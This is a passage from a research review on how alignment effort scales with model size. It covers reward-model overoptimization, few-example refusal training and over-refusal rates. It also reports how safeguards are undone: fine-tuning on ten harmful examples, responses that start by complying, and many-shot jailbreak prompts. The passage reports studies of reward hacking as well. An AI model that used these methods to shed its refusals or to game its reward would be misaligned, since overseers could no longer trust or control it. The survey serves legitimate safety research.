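Here α_eff is the local slope and Var(α) is the weighted variance of the exponents. The slope stays constant only if all the exponents are equal. Otherwise, a fit on small models underestimates the burden of large ones. If the failures that tests miss grow fastest, a fit on the detected failures underestimates it even more.

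The proof assumes that each part keeps the same exponent at every model size. A failure that levels off or disappears in large models breaks this assumption, and a small-model fit could then be too high. In the Qwen2.5 data, the slopes rose with size. For dispositions, the exponent was 0.48 over the full range but 0.71 from 3 billion weights upwards, and a curved fit gave a slope of about 0.99 at 72 billion, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.33. These checks were not preregistered and the intervals are wide, but they are a good reason not to use 0.48 as a forecast for a model with a trillion weights, where the burden might well grow as fast as the budget.

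For the same reason, averaging exponents across risks is a mistake. Canale simulates a developer whose typical risk has an exponent of exactly 1, but whose reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores behaviour) has an exponent of 1.15. The developer seems to keep pace for a long time and then runs out of budget, because the fastest-growing risk determines the total effort needed in the long run. The simulation uses made-up numbers and assumes that the effort needed for each risk adds up. The Qwen2.5 runs cast some doubt on that assumption, because training for truthfulness also cut risky dispositions by 16 percentage points, and training on dispositions cut false answers by 14.

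### Risks that grow and risks that shrink

Most research on size and safety measures how often models misbehave, not how much work it takes to stop them. The two don't always rise together. In the sycophancy runs, agreement with the user rose steeply with size in the untrained models, yet in two of its three runs the 72-billion-weight model needed at most 256 examples to stop. Trends in misbehaviour therefore can't settle whether alignment gets harder with size, and the trends themselves are inconsistent.

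Even for sycophancy alone, studies disagree about the effect of model size. Earlier studies that Canale reviews, including one on Google's PaLM models of up to 540 billion parameters, found that larger models were more sycophantic. *How Scaling VLMs Trades Cognitive Biases* (2025) reports the same for most of the vision-language models it covers, which take both images and text, though trick questions may simply have confused some of the larger models. But in *SycoPhantasy* (2026), where small vision-language models scored pictures of fantasy characters, larger models were less sycophantic, with a correlation of −0.96 between sycophancy and the logarithm of model size.

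Studies disagree partly because they use "sycophancy" for different behaviours. A model could easily get better at not echoing a persona's politics while getting worse at not overrating a picture. Later training also matters. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) measured resistance to sycophancy in five alignment-trained Qwen models and found that it rose with size. Yet two models with 4 billion weights, from different generations, scored 13.1 and 6.4, a larger difference than doubling the size made within either generation tested at two sizes. *SyPS* (2026) likewise found the least sensitivity to social cues in its largest model, with 70 billion weights, but results varied widely among models of 7 to 14 billion, so testing a model is more reliable than judging it by its size.

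Whether larger models are better at refusing depends on the attack. In the studies that Canale reviews, human red-teamers found chat models harder to break as the models grew from 2.7 to 52 billion weights. A benchmark of automated attacks found no relation between size and robustness within model families between 7 and 70 billion weights. Attacks that fill the prompt with examples of a compliant assistant needed fewer examples to work on larger models, presumably because larger models learn better from examples in a prompt. The safety tax fell with size in one early study, where training on human preferences reduced the capabilities of models below about 10 billion weights but improved those of models with 13 and 52 billion.

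*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen et al., 2024) found that larger models also tend to learn harmful behaviour faster from poisoned fine-tuning data, although Google's Gemma 2 family probably showed the reverse. This may be the same effect that let larger Qwen models learn from fewer corrective examples. A model that learns more from each example will learn more from both good and bad ones, so scale could reduce the number of examples alignment training needs while also making that training easier to undo.

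Studies of emergent misalignment show that a trend measured over a small range of model sizes can mislead. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. They then had the models complete 240 sentences unrelated to programming. Misalignment had a correlation of 0.67 with model size, and only two models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs. An earlier study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters had found a negative correlation, though it was not statistically significant. The 12 models came from four families and differed in more than size, so the apparent threshold of 200 billion parameters is tentative.

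### Choosing a recipe on small models

Developers test recipes on small models because they can't afford to try hundreds on a large one. For this purpose, a recipe's rank matters more than its cost at one size. If A beats B at 2 billion weights, A should beat B at 200 billion. This works approximately for skills. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares seven selections of fine-tuning data at 1.5 and 7 billion weights. The two best stayed on top but swapped places, the two worst stayed at the bottom, and the third-best fell to fifth.

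Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran the broadest test for alignment in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten failures, including jailbreaks, deception and sycophancy, in models with 2 to 7 billion weights. Each attempt took about half an hour on one GPU. They then applied a leading method for each failure to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The gains persisted for all ten failures on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and for almost all of them when another AI improvised multi-turn scenarios to provoke the failure.

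This is good evidence for the direction of the effect over a modest increase in model size. The increase was a factor of 4.7, while the largest K2 model is more than fifty times as big as a 7-billion-weight model. Chen and colleagues went further, to open models with 32 and 72 billion weights and an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, but there the agents searched directly on the large model. Those runs show that the search works at scale, but not whether a recipe found on a small model would have done as well.

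One attempt to carry a method from small models to a production model failed. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's unreliable labels, using Qwen models with 0.5 and 4 billion weights. One of the best methods closed 78% of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. On Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production data, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. The method relies on the untrained model's own preferences between two answers, and in the production setting these were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit those preferences properly. They also changed the data as well as the model, so the difference in size may not explain the failure.

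A training method that works at one model size can also fail at both smaller and larger sizes. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic documents to teach a model that unsafe behaviour belongs only in a specially marked context, so that later training on bad advice would do less damage outside it. The method worked on a model with 120 billion weights but did not carry over reliably to models of 30 and 550 billion from the same family, which the paper attributes to the method's sensitivity to training settings. Testing at only one size could therefore have led a developer to discard the method (at 30 billion) or trust it too much (at 120 billion). Retuning the settings at each size would make the comparison fairer but would use up much of the saving from working with small models.

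The best time to start alignment training can depend on whether the goal is refusals or values. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) compared adding short moral reflections throughout pretraining with adding them only at the end. At the larger scale tested, the late version resisted jailbreaks at least as well as the early one. On unfamiliar moral dilemmas, the early version's advantage was about 4 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion weights and 19 points for one with 3 billion. The larger model was also trained on five times as much text, so the increase can't be attributed to size alone. Still, a developer who ran only the smaller experiment could reasonably have decided that starting early wasn't worth the effort.

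A comparison at two or three sizes would have revealed that widening gap, and it takes far less compute than a full search on a large model. But it can't reveal a failure that is absent at every size tested. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose small models that already showed each failure, because a method can't reduce a failure the model doesn't have. If emergent misalignment from insecure code does become consistent only above 200 billion weights, a developer can't find out which recipe prevents it by comparing recipes at 7 billion.

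## Scaling laws for learned rewards

People can't rate the millions of responses a model writes during reinforcement learning, so learned rewards come from a second network, the reward model. It is usually a language model whose final layer outputs a single number, the reward r, instead of a next-token prediction. Annotators choose between pairs of responses, and training fits the rewards to their choices:

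P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. If A's reward is one point higher than B's, the predicted chance that an annotator picks A is about 73%. The main model, called the policy, then trains to earn high rewards. The whole procedure is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A learned reward is only a proxy for what people want, and a policy optimized against the reward model can exploit its errors. A developer who expects this optimization to scale like pretraining, where loss keeps falling as compute grows, will continue it for as long as the budget allows, despite this risk.

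### True reward rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much damage this does. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights on most of these labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

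They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks the one with the highest reward, so no weights change. In RL, the policy's weights do change. To measure how far either method moves the policy from its starting point, they used the KL divergence:

KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)), summed over possible responses y

Here π₀(y) is the probability of a response before optimization and π(y) its probability afterwards. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n it is log n − (n−1)/n. Gao and colleagues defined the distance d as the square root of the KL divergence and found that the gold reward R, set to zero at the start, follows

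best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

RL: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α governs the gain and β governs how strongly over-optimization reduces it.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.1 in the best-of-n formula. The true reward is 0.9 at d = 1, peaks at 2.5 at d = 5, and falls to 1.6 at d = 8. At d = 10 it is back to zero, and beyond that point the policy is worse than it was before optimization. The proxy reward can keep rising throughout, so a developer who watches only the proxy may see steady progress.

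These constants are only illustrative. A distance of 5 is a KL divergence of 25, which best-of-n would need about 200 billion samples per prompt to reach. In the RL formula, the same constants put the peak at a distance of about 8,100, so α and β mean different things for the two methods. RL also covers much more distance than best-of-n for the same improvement, so d is a poor measure for comparing them.

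Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula's constants also varied smoothly with proxy size. β fell as the proxy grew, so larger reward models allowed a higher and predictable peak. More comparisons helped too, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

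Gao and colleagues think the true reward falls mainly because optimization produces responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may reward length even when an answer is already too long. Simple random errors in the proxy would make the gain smaller than expected but wouldn't normally turn it into a loss. A penalty on KL divergence, a common safeguard, worked much like stopping early. It limited how far the model moved from its starting point but didn't improve the true reward at a given distance. That result may depend on the training settings.

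### The same hump without a reward model

DPO over-optimizes even though it trains directly on human comparisons and has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods. GPT-4 judged the summaries against human ones. As the models moved further from their starting point, their win rate rose and then fell. When the limit on this distance was loose, most runs performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

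Gao's RL formula fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted them about equally well. The evidence that win rates rise and then fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for either formula. The 1-billion-weight model over-optimized almost immediately, and the largest model did so much less. Smaller models also relied more on length, a simple feature that often correlates with human approval.

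Among models of the same size, neither the DPO loss nor the accuracy with which a model ranked the human comparisons was closely related to the quality of its summaries, so a developer can't use these training statistics to find where quality peaks. This differs from pretraining, where a lower loss usually means a better model.

### What more preference data buys

Better proxies should postpone the fall, and the usual way to improve a proxy is to collect more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much this helps. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

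√min(log M, K)

The square root of K is Gao's distance d, so the true reward at first rises in proportion to distance, as before. Once K passes roughly log M, the comparisons contain too little information to support further gains, and more optimization risks lowering the true reward. A developer should therefore let the policy move further only as the data grows, and much more slowly than the data grows. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a factor of 500, raises the distance limit of roughly √log M by about 40%.

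Aouad and colleagues tested the formula over that range, using a gold model with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, while a straight line in M explained only 57%. Log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain for that proxy, but the diminishing returns are clear. The trend held when simulated annotator noise flipped a third of the labels. However, they selected among responses from a fixed policy and have not yet tested the formula on a policy during training.

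Another option is to collect new comparisons during training, so that the reward model can learn about the responses the policy has started to write. Gao and colleagues calculate that doing this in k rounds adds βd log k to the true reward. Two rounds add 0.69βd, and four add twice as much. They assume that α and β stay constant from round to round. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes later work with a similar result, in which retraining slows over-optimization but each round helps less than the one before.

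Training a policy on more prompts can reduce its performance. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), overall performance fell as the share of newly collected training data rose from 10% to 50%, possibly because good prompts are scarce.

### Larger reward models and better judges

Whether a preference model improves with scale depends on what it judges. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights on about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, using votes as the preferences. On tests of spotting answers with planted errors or irrelevant content, the loss fell as a power law. On questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics and coding, the largest model improved steadily with more data, while the smallest didn't improve on any test. On subjective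 preferences, more data didn't improve models of any size.

Style explains part of this. As training went on, the models relied less on length and formatting, but some of the human and AI judges in the subjective tests still favoured long answers. After Wang and colleagues corrected for style, the largest model mostly did better than the 7-billion-parameter one, but more data still didn't help.

In the same study, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their largest model on three ordinary preference datasets and compared it with a model that had skipped the StackExchange training. The StackExchange training improved one coding score by up to 14%. Scores on safety tests, which include choosing between answering and refusing, rose or fell by less than 2%. Most were already above 90, but a harmlessness score between 60 and 70 also barely changed. Training on millions of technical answers evidently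 did little to teach the model when to refuse.

A more accurate reward model can train a worse policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained story-writing policies with reward models that state their verdicts in words. Some of these judges reasoned before answering, and others gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold judge on human-written stories, but the same gold judge preferred the policy trained with the verdict-only judge in seven of eight comparisons. Even among reasoning judges, one that was 79.2% accurate trained a better policy than a later version that was 82.3% accurate. The reasoning and verdict-only judges were trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause of the gap between them.

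Larger judges helped, even when they were larger than the policy. But the gold judge was trained on Reddit votes, and its scores were a questionable measure of quality. In one of the winning runs, 94% of the best policy's stories opened with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues showed 80 pairs of stories to a different AI judge, it picked the verdict-only side 42 times, close to the 40 expected by chance.

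Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, studied the whole RLHF procedure by training more than 20 models with up to 200 billion weights. The reward rose steadily during training, while scores on mathematics and coding improved quickly and then levelled off. With a 32-billion-weight reward model, the average gain on reasoning tasks was 4.4% for a 9-billion-weight policy but only 1.9% for a 200-billion-weight one. Larger reward models improved reasoning. On AlignBench, a test of general preferences, the smaller reward model gave clearly better results, and sampling 16 responses per prompt instead of fewer lowered the score.

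Hou and colleagues suspect that a larger reward model overfits the noise in human preferences. That would fit the other results, in which larger reward models helped reliably when a single gold model supplied consistent labels, as in the experiments by Gao's and Raychev's teams, but much less when the test was the preferences of varied people or AI judges.

Findings about policy size are less settled. Gao and colleagues compared only two policies and found that the larger one gained less but peaked at almost the same distance. In earlier work that Canale reviews, more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. A stronger policy may therefore need a stronger reward model, but none of these studies quantifies that need as an exponent for the alignment burden.

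### Rewards that a program can check

RL on checkable rewards needs no model of human taste, and its compute scaling is much closer to what developers expect from pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments and described the share of problems solved, R, as a function of compute C:

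R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed to achieve half of the possible gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. With B = 2, close to the value for the paper's best recipe, a run achieves 80% of the possible gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model closely predicted the scores over the next 50,000.

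The curve that Khatri and colleagues fit flattens toward a ceiling, so returns diminish, but it has no term that makes the score fall. The ceiling depends on the training recipe. In one set-up, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that led at small compute budgets fell behind at large ones, so Khatri and colleagues compare fitted curves instead of early scores.

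This regularity applies to new problems of the same kind as the training problems. With small batches, scores on these new problems kept improving while scores on other benchmarks stalled. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other worse. How well early training predicted later scores also varied with the training mix and the subject. In many cases the trained model solved more problems than the original model on the first try but fewer when both had 1,024 tries, so RL had made it more reliable and less varied.

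Hou's results suggest that the contrast comes from the type of reward more than from a difference between skills and alignment. Hou's team also used its reward model to score mathematics and code, and the gains on those skills levelled off while the reward kept rising. The teams used different models and training methods, so the comparison is loose. Still, skills trained with a learned reward seem to have the same problem, and some alignment goals might avoid it if a program could check them.

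### The law carried over, the advice did not

Learned rewards follow smooth, predictable curves, as pretraining loss does. But more optimization is not always better, because the curve for a learned reward can turn downwards. It helps to stop near the peak, and to move the peak with better reward models and new comparisons.

Following that advice requires some measure of the true reward. Refusal training has a usable one, at least for ordinary requests. The developer can track refusals of harmful and harmless prompts and stop when the model starts refusing fewer harmful prompts or more harmless ones. Most of the experiments above concerned general instructions, summaries, stories or reasoning, so it is still unclear where the peak lies for refusals. Rafailov's team did see a similar rise and fall in extra runs on data about helpful and harmless answers.

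Value training has no gold model. Gao's experiments could show the gold score falling because the gold model defined what was good, but they leave out any gap between what annotators choose and what people want. If annotators prefer an agent that sounds principled, the proxy score and new human ratings can both keep rising while the agent's conduct gets worse. A developer who knew the exact shape of the curve could still be unable to tell whether the model was past the peak.

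## Few examples: how refusal is installed and how easily it is lost

Gao's reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to become useful, but a model that learns from example responses can change its behaviour after far fewer examples. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made this widely known with *LIMA*, in which they fine-tuned a Llama model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 prompts and responses, without preference training or reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the rest themselves. In 43% of comparisons on 300 test prompts, people liked the model's response at least as much as GPT-4's. They also tended to prefer its responses to those of a same-sized model trained on 52,000 examples.

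Zhou and colleagues explained this with the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which style and format to use with people. Pretraining data includes patient explanations, sarcastic forum replies and spam, and a pretrained model can continue a text in any of these styles. If fine-tuning only has to pick one, a small set of examples should be enough. In tests on a smaller model, more varied prompts and better responses improved the results, while more examples of the same kind did little.

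In *LIMA*, "alignment" mostly means turning a text predictor into a helpful assistant. Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests. The trained model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit. With numbers this small, *LIMA* is only weak evidence about refusals, though it is strong evidence about style. Anyone who cites it to show that safety needs little data is carrying its finding about style over to safety.

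### Style saturates, reasoning doesn't

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis on skills. They fine-tuned pretrained Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or questions that take several steps to answer. Accuracy P grew with the number of examples D as a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

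where b is a constant fitted for each model and task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. The law can't hold forever, because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but it held across the range they tested, most consistently for tasks that require reasoning.

The models' mistakes explain why *LIMA* had looked so different. After about 100 examples, the models had mostly learned the required format, and further training barely reduced formatting errors but kept reducing reasoning errors. A reader who glanced at the answers after 100 examples might have thought the model had learned mathematics.

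GPT-4o made this mistake when it compared responses from two copies of an 8-billion-weight Llama model. Raghavendra and colleagues had trained one copy on the *LIMA* examples and the other on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The *LIMA* copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics copy 46.5%, but GPT-4o preferred the *LIMA* copy's response 84% of the time and the mathematics copy's less than 1% of the time. GPT-4o did prefer the specially trained copy on the multi-step questions, so such comparisons don't always fail.

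The wording of a refusal is a stock reply that resembles a format, and a model might learn it from a hundred examples or fewer. Deciding which requests to refuse is more like reasoning, and a model's judgment could keep improving with more data. A test made up only of harmful requests can't show whether a model has learned that judgment, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

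### Hundreds of refusals are enough, and sometimes ten

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, fine-tuned Llama and Falcon models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary instructions, plus 100 to 2,000 harmful instructions with safe responses, most of them refusals. Adding 100 of these examples made the models less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000 made them much less harmful. Scores on three standard benchmarks hardly changed.

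The same experiments suggest that the models had learned something about harm in pretraining. Even models trained without safety examples tended to say no when asked whether they agreed with a hateful claim, but they wrote an argument for it when told to. Safety examples helped bring what the models did into line with what they said, but the effect was narrow. Training on harmful questions ("How do I …?") protected less against harmful instructions ("Write a guide to …") than training on instructions did, although the two forms ask for the same thing.

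In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 examples to train reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, to respond safely much more often. They collected about 41,000 harmful requests and had DeepSeek-R1 reason about each one using a written safety policy. GPT-4o scored the results, and the team kept 1,000 of the best while balancing topics and sources. They trained five models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. The models responded safely to between 36% and 68% of prompts on four benchmarks before training, and to between 90% and 96% afterwards.

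The quality of the examples mattered far more than their number, as Zhou and colleagues had found for style. Wang, Tu and colleagues also trained the two smallest models on SafeChain, an earlier set of 40,000 examples. A random 1,000 of these brought the models to 66% and 67%, and all 40,000 brought both to 71%. The 1,000 STAR-1 examples brought them to 90% and 93%, and another 1,000 that GPT-4o had scored lower brought them to 76% and 84%.

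In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested safety training with as few as ten examples. Before this training, s1.1, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, responded safely to 38% of harmful prompts. Training on ten examples from STAR-1 raised this to 98%, the same as training on all 1,000. Ten examples from either of two other refusal sets raised it to 88% or 89%. Xie and colleagues conclude that safety training mainly activates knowledge the model already has.

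Ten examples may have been enough simply because they restored an earlier behavior instead of creating a new one. The s1.1 model was built from a chat model that had already been trained to refuse and scored 83% on the same tests. Training it to reason seems to have suppressed its refusals. Bianchi's team started with models that had no refusal training and needed several hundred examples, though the tests were different.

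### The missing half is harmless requests

Before Xie's team trained it, s1.1 answered all the harmless questions in XSTest, the benchmark of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. After training on ten examples, it answered between 30% and 52% of them, depending on the training set. Most of the safety gain from ten examples therefore came from a crude rule, something close to "refuse if it sounds bad". More data helped most when it also showed the model what not to refuse. After training on all 959 examples in R1-ACT, which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones, the model answered 81% of the harmless questions, compared with 44% after training on ten harmful examples. With STAR-1, which contains only harmful requests, the share rose less, from 30% after ten examples to 49% after 1,000. With a set of only direct refusals, 1,000 examples did no better than ten.

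Adding refusals to the training data can make a model refuse more harmless requests. In Bianchi's experiments, the model trained with 2,000 safety examples refused more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as a request for somewhere to "shoot a photo". Wang, Tu and colleagues reduced the problem by adding up to 915 harmless requests modelled on their harmful ones. For two of their models, the share of XSTest questions answered rose from 69% to 78%, while the safety score fell from 94% to 90%.

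In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) built the newest small dataset, Less Is Safer (LIS). Its 2,400 examples are split equally between harmful and harmless prompts. To choose the harmful half, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many simpler features. They identified features that were active more often on harmful prompts than on ordinary ones, then picked 1,200 prompts that covered as many of these features as possible for their length. For the other half, AI models rewrote harmless prompts until a safety classifier flagged them but a stronger judge still rated them harmless.

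The table compares LIS with two much larger sets on four safety benchmarks and five over-refusal benchmarks. The figures are average failure rates, so lower is better.

| Training set | Examples | Llama 3.1: unsafe responses | Llama 3.1: harmless requests refused | Qwen3.5: unsafe responses | Qwen3.5: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIS | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% | 9.7% | 15.9% |
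| TRIDENT-Edge, random part | 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.1% | 5.1% | 35.4% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% | 2.8% | 40.4% |
| WildJailbreak, random part | 2,400 | 17.7% | 36.8% | 10.2% | 33.2% |
| WildJailbreak, all | 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% | 10.1% | 28.5% |

Training Llama on a random eighth of TRIDENT-Edge made it almost as safe as training it on the whole set. This is the clearest sign that the small-data finding carries over to refusals, since the examples weren't specially selected. But the result doesn't hold everywhere. On Qwen, the full set cut unsafe responses by nearly half. On Llama, a hundredfold increase in WildJailbreak data cut them by more than a third, mostly by improving resistance to jailbreaks.

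LIS has the best overall balance on both models, but its name is misleading because it led to more unsafe responses than TRIDENT-Edge. On one set of jailbreak prompts, the Qwen model failed 26% of the time after training on LIS, compared with 9% after training on the full TRIDENT-Edge set. However, the model refuses far fewer harmless requests with LIS. The better choice depends on who will use the model, and a developer who expects determined attackers might reasonably prefer the larger set.

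### Ten examples can also undo it

Refusal is also easy to remove. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that fine-tuning on only ten harmful examples removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction, including kinds that the ten examples didn't cover. A Llama-2 chat model lost its safeguards after at most 100 examples. Developers typically use thousands or millions of examples to build such safeguards.

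Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it to. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the models on popular datasets of ordinary, harmless instructions, the models also became less safe, though to a lesser extent. A company that adapts a chatbot for schools could weaken its refusals without training it on any harmful examples, and might not notice if it tested only how well the chatbot taught.

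Extensive safety training didn't protect GPT-3.5 Turbo from ten examples, although a developer might expect behaviour trained on many examples to be more robust than behaviour trained on a few. More refusals of the same kind may only repeat what the model has already learned, without making it harder to unlearn.

### A change in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offered an explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared the next-token probabilities of a safety-trained model with those of its pretrained version at each position in harmful answers. The KL divergence between the two was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so safety training had mainly changed how a response begins.

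Refusal training only has to make the opening phrase of a refusal likely, because the pretrained model already tends to continue a refusal once it has begun. A pretrained Llama-2 model gave harmful responses to 69% of test prompts. When Qi, Panda and colleagues made its responses start with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. The model had learned from ordinary text that instructions for a crime rarely follow an apology and a refusal.

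Refusal is easily lost because safety training mostly changes the opening tokens of a response. When a response had already begun to comply, the safety-trained models often carried on, and their rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50%. Fine-tuning on harmful examples also changed the opening tokens most, and six small updates raised a Llama-2 chat model's rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 88%.

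Qi, Panda and colleagues also explain why refusal training tends to change only the opening of a response. People who write example refusals don't start by helping with a crime and then refuse, so the SFT data contains no such recoveries. In reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses from the first word never produces a half-harmful response, so the reward never penalizes one. In both cases, changing the opening is enough to get a low loss or a high reward, so there is no pressure to change the rest of the response.

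A different choice of examples can extend refusal training's effect deeper into the response. When Qi, Panda and colleagues trained a model on responses that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, it resisted several kinds of attack better. Limiting how far later fine-tuning could shift the opening tokens also helped preserve safety. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged version of DPO suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as standard DPO. The effect persisted well into the response, with average suppression over tokens 20 to 100 rising from 3.3 to 9.0.

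Even when a model's refusal behaviour is shallow, the model can still detect harm in what it is writing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open an assistant's turn partway through responses and examined models' internal activity at those markers. The activity distinguished harmful responses from harmless ones, and did so more clearly the further the response had gone. Standard training had not connected this signal to stopping the response.

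### Do models forget safety faster than skills?

Any fine-tuning can make a model forget what it learned earlier. The ten-example result shows that refusals are fragile, but that experiment included no comparable test of skills. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared the two more directly in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model on a capability task and a safety task in sequence, and then reversed the order. Each task had 2,261 examples.

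In all nine pairs of tasks, the model forgot more when the safety task came first. Averaged over the pairs, accuracy on the safety task fell 18 percentage points after capability training, while accuracy on the capability task fell 4 points after safety training. After one capability task, the model's ability to recognize toxic statements fell about 10 points more for statements about Muslims than on average.

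To explain the difference, Ung and colleagues looked at the shape of the loss around the weights the model had after the first task. If later training changes the weights by Δθ, the first task's loss rises by approximately

½ Δθᵀ H Δθ ≤ ½ ρ ‖Δθ‖²

where H describes how the loss curves in every direction and ρ is the curvature in the steepest one. A minimum with a large ρ is like a narrow valley, where a small step sideways takes the model a long way up. Two of the three safety tasks ended in much narrower valleys than the capability tasks did, and across all the tasks, curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting.

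These safety tasks have little to do with refusing, however. In one, the model labeled statements as toxic or not, and in another it answered multiple-choice questions about social bias. Both tested what the model could recognize, so they are arguably skills with a safety theme. The third task was closest to conduct, because the model had to respond gracefully after someone pointed out that it had said something unsafe. It had a wide valley, and the model forgot it least, losing at most 4.4 points. Ung and colleagues suggest that its format may be the reason, since it was the only task with free-form answers. Either way, the study doesn't establish that good conduct is more fragile than skill.

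Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose a cause that has nothing to do with the content of alignment training. They call it elasticity, the tendency of a fine-tuned model to return to its pretrained behaviour when someone trains it further. Their argument treats prediction as compression, since a model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits. Let γ₁ measure how poorly the model compresses a large pretraining dataset and γ₂ how poorly it compresses a small alignment dataset. As a third dataset is added, with size l relative to the alignment data,

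dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

where k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data, and Θ means "proportional to, up to a constant factor". With a trillion tokens of pretraining data and 100 million tokens of alignment data, k is 10,000, so the model's fit to the alignment data worsens on the order of 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches more.

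In their experiments, further fine-tuning made performance fall quickly at first, then more slowly as the model approached its pretrained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. If that trend continues, alignment may get harder to keep as models grow, even if it gets no harder to instil. Canale's alignment burden counts only the effort of reaching a target, so it leaves out the difficulty of keeping a model aligned afterwards.

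The theorem has two limits as an explanation of why refusals are fragile. It describes a model that fits all three datasets together, but real fine-tuning happens in sequence, and Ung's results depended on the order. It also applies to any small dataset, so what a model learns from a thousand coding examples should be as fragile as what it learns from a thousand refusals. Elasticity could therefore explain why models lose what they learned in fine-tuning more easily than what they learned in pretraining, but not why they would lose safety more easily than a skill learned from the same amount of data.

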